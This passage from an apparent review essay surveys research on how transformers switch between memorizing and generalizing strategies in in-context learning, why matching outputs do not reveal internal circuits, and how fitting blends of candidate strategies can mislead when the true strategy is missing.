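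Each training sequence favors M by an average of ΔL, the difference between G's loss and M's loss on the training tasks. For an ideal learner, the evidence would therefore grow in proportion to the number of training steps, N. Real networks learn less and less from each step, and their loss typically falls as a power law,

L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α.

Wurgaft and colleagues sum A/n^α over the first N steps and divide by a predictor's loss, which represents what an ideal learner would gain in one step. The result is an effective amount of data, γN^(1−α). If α is 0.5, training for four times as many steps only doubles this amount.

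In this step, the division should give M and G each their own γ because their losses differ, and the evidence term would then cancel out. Wurgaft and colleagues use one γ for both, so their formula is better read as a plausible form to test against data than as a strict derivation.

The prior odds depend on Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a predictor. Each predictor gets a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), so simpler predictors start with an advantage. The exponent β adjusts the size of that advantage. If K is 10,000 bits for M and 2,500 bits for G, then G starts out 2^7,500 times as likely as M when β is 1, and 2^50 times as likely when β is 0.5.

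Putting the two terms together gives

log odds on M = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β,

where ΔK^β is shorthand for ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β). The odds are even when the two terms are equal, so the crossover from G to M comes at step

N* = [ΔK^β / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.05 and the complexity penalty ΔK^β is 5, the ratio in the brackets is 100 and the crossover comes at 100², or 10,000, steps.

| Training steps | Evidence for M | Evidence minus penalty | M's share of the forecast |
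|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 40,000 | 10 | 5 | 99% |

Doubling the ratio to 200 moves the crossover to 40,000 steps. A larger D raises the ratio because M has more tasks to store and because M and G become more alike, which shrinks ΔL. The crossover time given by the formula therefore grows faster than D. As the first row of the table shows, the formula also predicts that a network matches G almost perfectly at step 0. No untrained network does this, so Wurgaft and colleagues leave out the earliest part of training.

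Nobody can compute K exactly, so the researchers estimate it by file compression. For each predictor, they bundle the Python code with any data it needs, such as M's table of training urns. They compress the bundle with each of four standard programs and use the smallest file size as the estimate. M's file grows with D, while G's stays the same size.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on the urn task, linear regression and a classification task. In the classification task, the network receives a series of labeled items and then has to label a noisy copy of one of them. M looks up the label in its stored training items and ignores the context, while G copies the label from the context.

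The researchers fitted only three constants, α, β and γ, separately for each of 72 maps. Each map covers 11 training runs that differ in D but share a task, network width and context length. They fitted the constants to the networks' outputs at 80 percent of the combinations of training step and D, and kept the other 20 percent for testing. Fitting separate mixture weights at every combination, as Park and colleagues did, would take over 900 numbers for many of these maps.

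The formula closely reproduced the networks' outputs, with a mean R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.97 for regression, mean agreement of 0.92 for classification, and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. These scores are high partly because M and G agree on many inputs, where any blend of the two does well.

Comparing M's predicted share, p, with the relative distance is a harder test. The two correlated at 0.99 for regression, 0.98 for classification and 0.99 for the urns. The researchers did not fit the constants to the relative distance, but they calculated that distance from the same networks' outputs, so it is not independent evidence. The held-out combinations also belong to the same maps as the fitted ones, so success on them shows that three constants can describe a whole map, but not that constants from one network apply to another.

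Removing any of the three constants made the fit worse. Without α, the formula predicts that networks memorize much too early, and without β, it penalizes complexity far too heavily.

The formula predicts that M's share eventually approaches 100 percent, but the researchers report that in networks trained at a constant learning rate, the relative distance often leveled off before reaching M. Lowering the learning rate during training brought some networks closer to the predicted curve. In the regression task, however, this worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to build up at the start of training but failed when it took 5,000.

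### Complexity measured in the weights

Carroll and colleagues propose a similar trade-off but measure complexity in the network's weights. They use singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian inference in models where many settings of the weights give the same function. Imagine a learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. After n samples, its log odds on the settings near dMMSE (M in the regression task) over those near ridge regression (G) are approximately

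n · (ℓ_ridge − ℓ_dMMSE) − log n · (λ_dMMSE − λ_ridge),

where ℓ is the loss and λ is the local learning coefficient. This coefficient is roughly the number of parameters that a solution effectively uses. It is low if the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss much. A solution of that kind occupies more of the space of possible weights, so it starts with more probability.

With made-up gaps of 0.01 in loss and 10 in λ, dMMSE becomes the preferred candidate at about 9,100 samples. Doubling the gap in λ delays the switch to about 19,800 samples, slightly more than double, whereas doubling the ratio in the earlier example quadrupled the wait. Carroll and colleagues use their formula only for qualitative predictions, because networks learn by gradient descent and not by updating probabilities over weights.

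The researchers expect three cases, depending on the number of tasks. With few tasks, dMMSE has both a lower loss and a lower λ than ridge regression, so the network should move straight to dMMSE. With an intermediate number, dMMSE has a lower loss but a higher λ, so the network should pass near ridge regression first. With many tasks, the gap in loss is so small that the network should still be near ridge regression when training ends.

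To check this, the researchers estimated λ for trained networks by sampling weights near their final values and measuring how much the loss rose on average. Among the networks that ended near dMMSE, λ increased with D and passed the value for ridge regression at about the D where transient generalization began. Above 32 tasks, λ stopped rising even though the networks had more to store. The researchers suggest that these networks may have approximated dMMSE incompletely.

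The measurements have other gaps. No network reached dMMSE at high D, so λ could not be estimated for the case where it must be large for the theory to hold. At low D, the estimates for the final networks had not fully settled. Estimates made throughout training gave mixed results. For some values of D, λ spiked around the time a network's behavior began to move away from ridge regression, as the theory suggests, but for larger values of D where generalization was transient, the spike was weaker or absent.

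### A race and a storage limit

Gibson and colleagues give different causes for the two boundaries in the Markov-chain task. They attribute the lower one, at about 94 chains, to a race between subcircuits, the parts of the network that carry out each strategy. If the output is a blend of two subcircuits' forecasts, training increases the share of whichever gives the correct next symbol a higher probability, and each subcircuit learns at a rate proportional to its share. A subcircuit with an 80 percent share learns four times as fast from the same error as one with a 20 percent share. A small early lead can therefore determine which subcircuit ends up with the larger share, even if the other would eventually have reached a lower loss.

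Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, but forming 2-Gen does not, so more chains make 2-Gen more likely to form first. The researchers tested this explanation by interfering with training. Slowing the learning of the attention pattern that 2-Gen needs moved the boundary between memorizing and 2-Gen to about twice as many chains. Speeding up memorizing, by giving a later part of the network the identity of the chain that produced the sequence, raised the boundary about tenfold.

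A network can also change candidates when memorizing isn't competing with them, as in the sudden jump from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. Gibson and colleagues studied this jump in a simplified transformer trained on an unlimited supply of chains. Two numbers controlled it, one for how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol and one for how strongly the second layer uses the result. Near 1-Gen, the loss hardly depends on either number, but small statistical regularities in random chains slowly increase both until the loss suddenly drops. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the symbol before the current one. As the researchers' theory had predicted, removing this regularity made the first number grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

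They propose that the upper boundary, near 7,000 chains, comes from a limit on what the network can represent. A memorizing network condenses the context into a list of numbers that identifies the chain, then converts this list into a forecast. In a simplified network built this way, they looked for the largest number of chains at which memorizing still beat 2-Gen on the training data. This number grew roughly exponentially with the length of the list, up to about 100 entries. Removing one layer from the part that converts the list into a forecast cut the number of chains tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that produces the list made little difference. The limit therefore seems to come from retrieving the right transition probabilities, not from recognizing the chain.

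### Strategies that help each other

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategy a network ends with can help an earlier one form, even though the two compete. They trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each context contained two labeled characters and a third to label, which was always the same character as one of the first two. A character's label never changed during training, so the network could either copy the label from the context or remember it.

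The networks first copied labels from the context and later switched to a hybrid strategy, in which they remembered the character's label but relied on finding it in the context. To tell the two apart, the researchers swapped the labels in the context. A network that copies gives the swapped label, and one that uses the hybrid strategy gives the original.

The switch happened almost entirely in the first layer. When the researchers put the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as before, except for checkpoints from the very start of training. Both strategies therefore used nearly the same second layer.

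The shared layer helps copying emerge. The researchers trained a network on data where the labels changed from one context to the next, so only copying could work, and learning stalled for a long time. When they started again with the second layer from the end of the ordinary run and held it fixed, the network soon learned to copy. They repeated the test with second layers from a run on data that only the hybrid could solve. These layers helped only if they came from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run.

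The strategies also compete, because the first layer has to work differently for each. Networks that had fully learned the hybrid did not start copying when the researchers switched them to the ordinary data. Singh and colleagues call this mix of cooperation and competition "coopetition". In their account, copying appears first because it lowers the loss, shares parts with the hybrid and forms faster, and it later fades because the hybrid ends with a slightly lower loss.

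This account suggests that removing the hybrid's final advantage would make copying last. In the original data, the context usually contained a different drawing of the character to be labeled. When the researchers used the same drawing in both places, copying became more reliable and did not fade. When they blocked copying, the hybrid still emerged on nearly the same schedule, so copying is not a necessary step toward it.

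### Generalizing as unfinished memorizing

In all these accounts, M and G are separate solutions. Turnbull and Simon (2026), however, argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that in the regression task G is approximately an early, incomplete version of M. They studied kernel regression, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between a new input and the training inputs. Kernel regression cannot develop new internal features or circuits, yet in their theory it still approaches ridge regression (G) and then moves to dMMSE (M) as the number of training sequences grows.

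Kernel regression learns the low-degree polynomial parts of a function first. Here the function is dMMSE, whose low-degree parts depend on basic statistics of the training tasks, such as their mean and variance, and whose higher-degree parts depend on finer statistics. Dropping the parts of dMMSE above the third degree leaves approximately ridge regression.

In the earlier example, the two training slopes, 1 and −1, have mean 0 and variance 1, like the normal distribution that ridge regression assumes. The best linear estimate based on those two statistics is the ridge estimate, 0.4. The slopes differ from the normal distribution in finer statistics, such as the average fourth power, which is 1 for the slopes and 3 for the normal distribution. A learner has to pick up such differences before it can move toward the dMMSE estimate of 0.96.

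Turnbull and Simon derived their learning curves without fitting them to training runs. The curves agreed with experiments on up to 50,000 sequences, and the theory extends them to 10¹² sequences. When they removed the finer statistics from transformers' training tasks but kept the number of tasks the same, memorization was substantially delayed. They conclude that generalization depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a normal distribution rather than on the number of tasks.

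### Unlimited training

The accounts differ most clearly on what would happen if training never stopped. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, evidence keeps growing while the penalty stays fixed, so the model's behavior eventually matches M whenever M has a lower loss. The theory used by Carroll and colleagues implies the same, and Turnbull and Simon expect kernel regression to memorize fully with enough data. Gibson and colleagues expect this only below their upper boundary. For Singh and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the earlier strategy has a higher final loss than the competing one.

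The regression networks that stayed near ridge regression do not fit easily with the theory that Carroll and colleagues use. Lack of storage is an unlikely reason, because one of these networks had 2.65 million weights and the tasks to memorize, about 256 of eight numbers each, total only 2,048 numbers. The work of Gibson and colleagues suggests that retrieving the right task may be harder than storing it. Carroll and colleagues also raise the possibility that gradient descent departs from Bayesian inference here.

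Wurgaft and colleagues think the networks may need much more training. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks were still moving closer to both predictors, and faster toward M. But it is an extrapolation to say the networks would eventually move to M, and the leveling off that Wurgaft and colleagues saw at a constant learning rate is a reason not to assume it.

### Compressed files as a measure of complexity

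File size measures how hard a predictor is to write in Python, which may differ from how hard it is for a transformer to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues left the PyTorch library out of the files because all the predictors use it, and they acknowledge that some of its operations may be easier for a transformer than others. Their fitted β also fell as the networks got wider, so the same file gets a smaller penalty in a wider network. The researchers can determine the size of that penalty only by fitting β.

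The measure failed in three of the classification conditions. With few training items, the networks stayed very close to M, although M's loss was hardly lower than G's. This suggests that remembering a few items is much easier for a transformer than copying from the context, but the two compressed files were about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of G's code by five in these conditions, and the fit was then good, though the formula still gave M too little weight in some cases. They made this correction after seeing the mismatch, so these three maps support the formula less strongly than the others do.

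The transformer experiments of Turnbull and Simon raise a further doubt. Removing the finer statistics should hardly change M's penalty, because the compressed size of a list of tasks depends mainly on how many numbers it contains. The formula could then explain the delay in memorizing only if the loss gap between M and G had shrunk. Calculating that gap for the altered tasks would test this directly.

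The local learning coefficient avoids some of these problems because it depends on the network's design. But researchers can estimate it only for a network that has already learned the solution, so they cannot use it to predict when a network will leave G.

### Does the fit show that training is Bayesian?

A formula based on Bayes' rule can fit a model's behavior even if nothing in the network calculates posterior odds. For example, gradient descent also produces an S-shaped move from G to M if it gradually adjusts each predictor's share in a blend. The formula has adjustable exponents for the evidence and the penalty, so it can fit many such curves. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude only that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian under their two assumptions, and they do not claim to describe the mechanism.

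Experiments that change how a network learns are more informative than a close fit. Gibson and colleagues slowed one part of the network without changing the training data or the candidates. Every candidate's loss and file size therefore stayed the same, but the boundary moved by a factor of two. Wurgaft and colleagues could account for this by fitting new constants, since their prior is meant to reflect the training method, but they could not have predicted the size of the shift. They would also first have to extend their formula, because the two candidates it covers are not the pair at this boundary, 1-Mem and 2-Gen.

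The results of Singh and colleagues are harder to fit into a contest between two fixed hypotheses, where a rival can only take probability away from G. In their experiments, a second layer from a network that had partly learned the rival strategy made copying emerge sooner. This happened early in training, a period that Wurgaft and colleagues exclude, so it does not contradict their formula, but it means the formula cannot explain how a network first comes to resemble G.

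## Why matching outputs do not identify the internal computation

The statement that a network "uses ridge regression" can mean three things: that the network computes the same function as ridge regression, giving the same output for every input; that it also reaches that output by the same steps; or that particular parts of the network, such as a certain attention layer, carry out those steps. These claims correspond to Marr's computational, algorithmic and implementation levels, which *Position* (Eberle, McGee et al., 2025) applies to language models. Matching outputs support only the first claim, and only for inputs like those the researcher tested.

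The urn task shows how one function can have different steps. To compute the generalizing predictor G, one program counts the balls of each color and divides at the end. Another keeps only its current forecast and the number of draws n, and adjusts the forecast for red after each ball:

new forecast = old forecast + (x − old forecast)/(n + m + 1),

where m is the number of colors and x is 1 if the new ball is red and 0 if it is not. After three reds and a blue, both programs forecast 2/3. If the next ball is red, the second program adds (1 − 2/3)/7 and gets 5/7, and the first gets (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), which is the same. No series of draws can tell the programs apart, but a look at what they store can.

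### A limit on what outputs can show

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, prove when an experiment can establish a claim about a network's internals. In each trial, the experimenter sets part of the network, lets it run and records something. If θ is the network's true mechanism and θ′ is a rival that would make the claim false, the average evidence from a trial is the KL divergence between the results the two would produce. The experimenter can choose the best mix of trials but has to rule out the closest rival, so the evidence per trial is

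D* = max_w min_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a),

where a runs over the available kinds of trial, w_a is the share of trials of kind a, and P^a is the distribution of their results.

Suppose a test is allowed to accept a false claim at most 5 percent of the time. If D* is zero, the test will also accept a true claim at most 5 percent of the time, no matter how many trials the experimenter runs. If D* is positive, a test that is sure to eventually accept a true claim needs at least log₂(20)/D* trials on average, with D* in bits.

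The researchers illustrate the case of zero with two networks of four on-off units. In the recurrent network, each unit reads the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on, with occasional random errors. The other network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, also with errors. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output unit two updates later. In the recurrent network, each of the other three units influences the output by two routes whose effects cancel. At the error rates the researchers chose, the output equals the input about 58 percent of the time in both networks.

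Trials that only set this input and read this output therefore give no evidence about which network is which. Recording one interior unit after the first update does distinguish them, because that unit depends on three others in the recurrent network and on only one in the chain. Each trial with this recording gives about a quarter of a bit of evidence, so the odds reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reaches the same odds in about four trials.

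He and colleagues also prove that, for any one chosen delay, every recurrent network has a counterpart without recurrence that gives the same outputs at that delay. The two networks need not match at other delays.

### Equal accuracy with different circuits

Ordinary training also produces networks that behave alike but differ inside. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a binary sequence was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. To find which of the six hidden units carried the running answer, they stopped a network partway through a sequence and replaced some units' values with those from a run on another sequence. If the final answer then followed the other sequence, those units had carried the information. The smallest set that worked more than 90 percent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen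 and four in one.

These counts are evidence that the components differ, but the steps could still be the same. A network might update an odd-or-even value the same way whether it stores the value in two units or four. The counts also depend on the 90 percent cutoff.

The researchers found similar variation in ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seeds. In one task, a sentence names two people, mentions one of them again and should end with the other's name. All ten models were 91 to 99 percent accurate. Two of them needed only one attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) to carry the answer, four needed two, and three needed three. The smallest set found in the last model had five.

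Circuits also changed within a run. From step 20,000 to the end of one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent. However, accuracy is a coarse measure, and comparing the models' full output probabilities might have revealed some of this change.

### Gradient descent or a second-order method

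In 2022 and 2023, several groups proposed that transformers solve regression problems in context by running gradient descent internally, perhaps one step per layer. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that the networks do something closer to a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error. On noise-free problems, both methods converge to the ordinary least squares solution, so the final predictions could not show which one the networks were using.

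Write S for XᵀX. Gradient descent repeats the update

ŵ ← ŵ + η(Xᵀy − Sŵ),

where η is the step size. Their example of a second-order method, Iterative Newton, improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

M ← 2M − MSM, with ŵ = MXᵀy.

Suppose gradient descent and Newton iteration are each used to estimate a single weight, and the first estimate from each misses the least-squares answer by 90 percent. Each further step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 0.9, while each further Newton iteration squares it. Six Newton iterations reduce the error to about 0.1 percent, which takes gradient descent 64 steps. Every Newton estimate in this example is also a gradient descent estimate, so the methods differ only in how quickly they approach the answer.

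Fu and colleagues measured how much progress each layer makes in a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 weights. They froze the network and trained a new output layer for each of its layers, which gave them a prediction at every depth. For each prediction, they found how many Newton iterations and how many gradient descent steps produced the most similar errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

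In a second test, the inputs varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others. This slows gradient descent, which needed about 2,000 steps to converge. A transformer trained on such problems still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as before.

This evidence counts strongly against one plain gradient step per layer, but it does not identify the steps the network takes. Another second-order method, BFGS, also kept pace with the layers, so Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate some method of this type. They also proved that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but 21 iterations would then take 29 layers, so their 12-layer network must have worked in some other way. A trained output layer also shows only what information can be read from a layer, and later layers may not use that information.

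Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) showed that a modified form of gradient descent can imitate Newton's iterations by indirectly building an approximate inverse of S. Fu and colleagues count this as support for their view because the modified form reaches second-order speed. But it also means that second-order speed does not rule out every algorithm called gradient descent.

### Two algorithms for tracking a shuffle

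Researchers can sometimes distinguish algorithms that produce the same outputs by working out in advance what each would look like inside the network. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* for a task in which a model reads a series of shuffles of three or five objects and reports the order of the objects after each one. They mostly used Pythia models, trained on sequences of 100 shuffles.

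A step-by-step algorithm applies one more shuffle at each layer. An associative algorithm combines neighboring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so seven rounds are enough for 100 shuffles. A parity-associative algorithm first works out the parity of the final order, which is whether reaching that order takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps. This rules out half the possible orders, and the algorithm then finds the right one among the rest by combining shuffles as before.

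To see which algorithm a model had learned, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the order or its parity from each layer. They also used activation patching, in which they ran the model on a sequence with a different first shuffle, restored the original internal activity for the start of the sequence at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. Patching tests whether the model uses the information, while a probe shows only that it is present.

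In every model, a probe could read the final order of sequences up to a length that grew roughly exponentially with depth, so the researchers found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. The models fell into two groups that differed on four tests.

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for parity | Fails, or succeeds only at the last layer | Succeeds from early layers |
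| Activation patching | No region where only the parity is missing | A region in the middle layers where only the parity is missing |
| Early attention heads | None select the odd shuffles | Some select the odd shuffles |
| Sequences longer than about 100 | Order and parity fail at the same length | Parity stays correct for longer than the order |

The probes and the patching always put a model in the same group, which makes the division more convincing than either method would alone. However, the researchers describe these signatures as "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms, and the real mechanism is probably more complex than the sketch of either algorithm.

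The last test in the table uses only outputs. Both groups were accurate on sequences of the training length but made different kinds of errors on longer ones. They also made different errors early in training, when the parity-associative models learned the parities before the full orders. Errors can therefore give evidence about the steps even when correct answers do not. The researchers later used performance on different sequence lengths to classify models without repeating the internal tests.

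The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-associative one otherwise. First training a model to predict parity pushed it toward the parity-associative algorithm.

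### Circuits behind the Markov-chain phases

The phases in the Markov-chain task initially described behavior, and Gibson and colleagues looked for matching changes inside their two-layer transformers. They tracked how much the first attention layer attends to the previous symbol, how much the second attends to symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, and how many positions each layer effectively attends to.

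When the outputs matched 1-Gen or 1-Mem, the first layer spread its attention over the whole sequence. When they matched 2-Gen or 2-Mem, it focused on the previous symbol. The second layer matched the current symbol to its earlier occurrences under 2-Gen but spread its attention widely under 2-Mem. These measurements changed at the same boundaries as the behavior when plotted against training time and the number of chains. They do not distinguish 1-Gen from 1-Mem, which have the same first-layer attention pattern.

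To distinguish 1-Gen from 1-Mem, the researchers traced the network's circuits by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measuring how much the forecast changed. Under 1-Gen, the network turned symbol frequencies directly into a forecast and hardly used the current symbol, whereas under 1-Mem it combined the frequencies with the current symbol to retrieve a stored chain.

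The circuit for 2-Gen was an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads out what came next. For 2-Mem, the network instead encoded each neighboring pair of symbols as a list of numbers and averaged the lists into a single task vector, which a later layer used to make the forecast. When the researchers moved a task vector from a sequence generated by chain B into one generated by chain A, the network used chain B's transition table to make its forecast, which is direct evidence that the task vector determines which chain the network uses. The vectors also appeared to encode the posterior probabilities of the training chains rather than the pair counts, much as the formula for 2-Mem would suggest.

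However, 2-Gen does not require an induction head. The simplified network that Gibson and colleagues used to study the limit on memorizing could form task vectors but not induction heads. With many training chains and task vectors of at least about 100 numbers, the number of entries in a ten-state transition table, its loss approached that of 2-Gen on both familiar and new chains. A full transformer also showed the usual four phases when the researchers forced its second attention layer to attend equally to every position, provided its internal vectors were about that long. A match with 2-Gen therefore does not show which of two different mechanisms, induction heads or task vectors, produced it.

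Park and colleagues looked for the memorized chains inside the network. They could reconstruct training transition tables from feed-forward neurons when the network's behavior matched a memorizing predictor, including after it had returned from 2-Gen to 2-Mem. They could not do so during the 2-Gen phase. This fits the behavioral account, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary, and the reconstruction could also have failed because the tables were stored in a form the method could not recover.

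### Accurate orbits without Newtonian mechanics

A model can also match a familiar theory's predictions without being able to apply the theory to other questions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. Newtonian mechanics gives both these positions and the force on each planet from the bodies' masses, relative positions and velocities.

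The researchers trained the model further on a small sample of true forces, but it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law of gravity implied by the model's force predictions. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include the distance between the bodies. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

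Vafa and colleagues took a model trained on the board game Othello and further trained it to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed the same legal next moves as the true one. This suggests that the model had kept the information it needed to predict legal moves but not all the other details of the board.

These tests show how a model adapts to a new task, so they are only indirect evidence about the steps it uses for the old one. A network might represent forces in a form that brief further training fails to use. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more specific cause. The orbit model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, and its internal representations captured the layout of space only roughly, which would make distances hard to compute.

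Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a simpler version of the task with continuous coordinates. When the network was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the orbital ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The researchers call the first network Keplerian, because it seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, and the second Newtonian. The probes do not show that either network uses these quantities. Both quantities follow from the planet's position and velocity, so it is unsurprising that probes can recover both from each network to some degree.

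### When the function is enough

To predict a network's outputs on a known range of inputs, a researcher may only need to know what function it computes there, not how the network computes it. Park and colleagues predicted how well their networks would do on new chains by blending the forecasts of four formulas, without knowing which circuits produced the outputs. In the orbit experiments of Liu and colleagues, the networks with long contexts predicted future positions more accurately than the Newtonian network, even though the Newtonian network was closer to the physical law.

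Evidence from a model's internals can also be wrong. Researchers often use a batch of prompts to estimate how well a circuit works, then report whether it passes a threshold. In tests on GPT-2 models, He and colleagues found that when a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts still supported it 38 percent of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16 percent of the time. Their procedure keeps the error rate below a chosen limit, but for circuits in larger language models it took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim.

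Knowing which function a model computes on the tested range is not enough to predict its behavior on inputs outside that range or after the network itself changes. The two kinds of shuffle-tracking model were equally accurate up to about their training length, then failed in different ways on longer inputs. The orbit model predicted positions almost perfectly before the researchers trained it to predict forces, but that accuracy was no guide to the poor result of the force training.

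## When the true strategy is not among the candidates

In the urn example, the two training urns contain 20 and 80 percent red balls. Suppose a network predicts red with probability 0.70 after three red balls and one blue. A blend of 34 percent M and 66 percent G gives exactly this forecast. A rule that adds half a ball to the count of each color, instead of the whole ball G adds, gives the same forecast, since (3 + 0.5)/(4 + 1) = 0.70. Like G, this rule is a Bayesian predictor that does not store the training urns, but its prior gives more weight to urns that are nearly all one color.

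The two explanations give different forecasts after four blue balls. M predicts red with probability 0.202 and G with 0.167, so the blend predicts 0.179, while the add-half rule predicts 0.5/5, or 0.10. No blend of M and G can go below 0.167, so this context alone would show that a candidate is missing. But M and G differ by only 0.036 here, compared with 0.098 after three reds and a blue. A researcher looking for inputs on which the listed candidates disagree would probably skip this context unless they had already thought of the add-half rule or something like it.

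Testing more contexts helps, but the fitted weights can still be misleading. Suppose a network follows the add-half rule exactly, and a researcher fits one blend to all four-ball contexts from the training urns. The blend with the smallest average squared error is 9 percent M and 91 percent G.

| Reds among four balls | M | G | Best blend | Network (add-half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.202 | 0.167 | 0.170 | 0.10 |
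| 1 | 0.235 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.765 | 0.667 | 0.676 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.90 |

The weight on M suggests that the network has begun to memorize the urns, which is false.

### Choosing among models that are all wrong

Statisticians call a set of models misspecified if none of them produced the data. As data accumulate, the posterior probability of the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth then approaches 1. Suppose the balls come from an urn that is 60 percent red, but the list contains only the 20 percent and 80 percent urns. After 60 reds and 40 blues, the 20 extra reds make the odds on the 80 percent urn 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one, although that urn did not produce the balls. A high posterior probability therefore shows only that the other models on the list fit the data worse.

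Statisticians judge whether the winning model is any good by comparing it directly with the data, and the simplest such check is absolute fit. In the table, the best blend has a root-mean-square error of 0.048 against the network's forecasts, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. M and G differ by 0.069 on the same contexts, so the error is about 70 percent as large as the difference the researcher is trying to measure.

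Residuals, the errors that remain after fitting, can also form a pattern. Here, whenever the counts are unequal, the network's forecast is further from one half than the blend's. Random noise would move the forecast closer to one half in some contexts and further away in others. The pattern suggests that the network adds less than a whole ball to each count, which is a clue to the missing rule.

Another check is to simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data, preferably on a feature not used in the fit. This is especially useful when the researcher sees only choices, not probabilities. For example, the fitted model might predict the right number of correct answers but put the mistakes on the wrong problems.

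In a recovery test, the researcher applies the whole procedure to artificial data from known strategies. If the procedure can't recover a strategy that is on the list, its results for real networks mean little. Testing a strategy that is not on the list is just as useful. A researcher who ran the add-half rule through the urn analysis would find that it gets a 9 percent weight on M, and would know not to treat such a small weight as evidence of memorization.

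### Sorting children and networks by four rules

Developmental psychologists argued about omitted strategies for decades, first in children and then in neural networks. Their main example was the balance scale task, which Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget developed. A child sees a beam with weights on pegs at various distances from the center, and predicts whether the left side will fall, the right side will fall or the beam will balance. In 1976, Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules, which Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, describe as follows:

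- Rule I compares only the number of weights.
- Rule II also compares the distances, but only if the numbers of weights are equal.
- Rule III always considers both, and guesses or muddles through when they point to different sides.
- Rule IV multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the products, called torques. This is the correct rule.

Siegler gave each child several problems of each type and assigned the rule that matched the child's answers. The table shows four types. Its last column illustrates an unlisted rule, which adds weight and distance on each side.

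| Left side | Right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights on peg 4 | 3 weights on peg 2 | Balance | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| 4 weights on peg 2 | 2 weights on peg 3 | Left | Left | Guess | Left | Left |
| 3 weights on peg 1 | 2 weights on peg 4 | Left | Left | Guess | Right | Right |
| 4 weights on peg 1 | 2 weights on peg 2 | Left | Left | Guess | Balance | Left |

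A child who adds weight and distance gives the same answers as Rule IV on three of the four problems. With a lenient enough cutoff, the method would classify this child as understanding torque.

McClelland (1989), in *Parallel distributed processing*, applied the same idea to a neural network during training. The network had no explicit rules. It received the weights and distances as inputs, processed each in its own pair of hidden units, and combined them in two output units. According to Schapiro and McClelland, the training set contained all 625 problems with one to five weights on one of five pegs on each side, plus nine extra copies of every problem with equal distances, so weight alone decided the outcome more often than distance did. When McClelland sorted the network's answers by Siegler's rules, the network appeared to go through the stages seen in children and the transitions between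 them.

The resemblance depended on how the network was trained. Schmidt and Shultz (1992), in *An investigation of balance scale success*, varied the training set, the updating method and the network's structure. Whenever a change slowed learning, more of the runs looked psychologically realistic. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994), in *Modeling cognitive development on balance scale phenomena*, used cascade-correlation, in which the network adds units as it learns. They reported a better fit to children's data than any earlier rule-based or network model.

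### Grouping answers without preset rules

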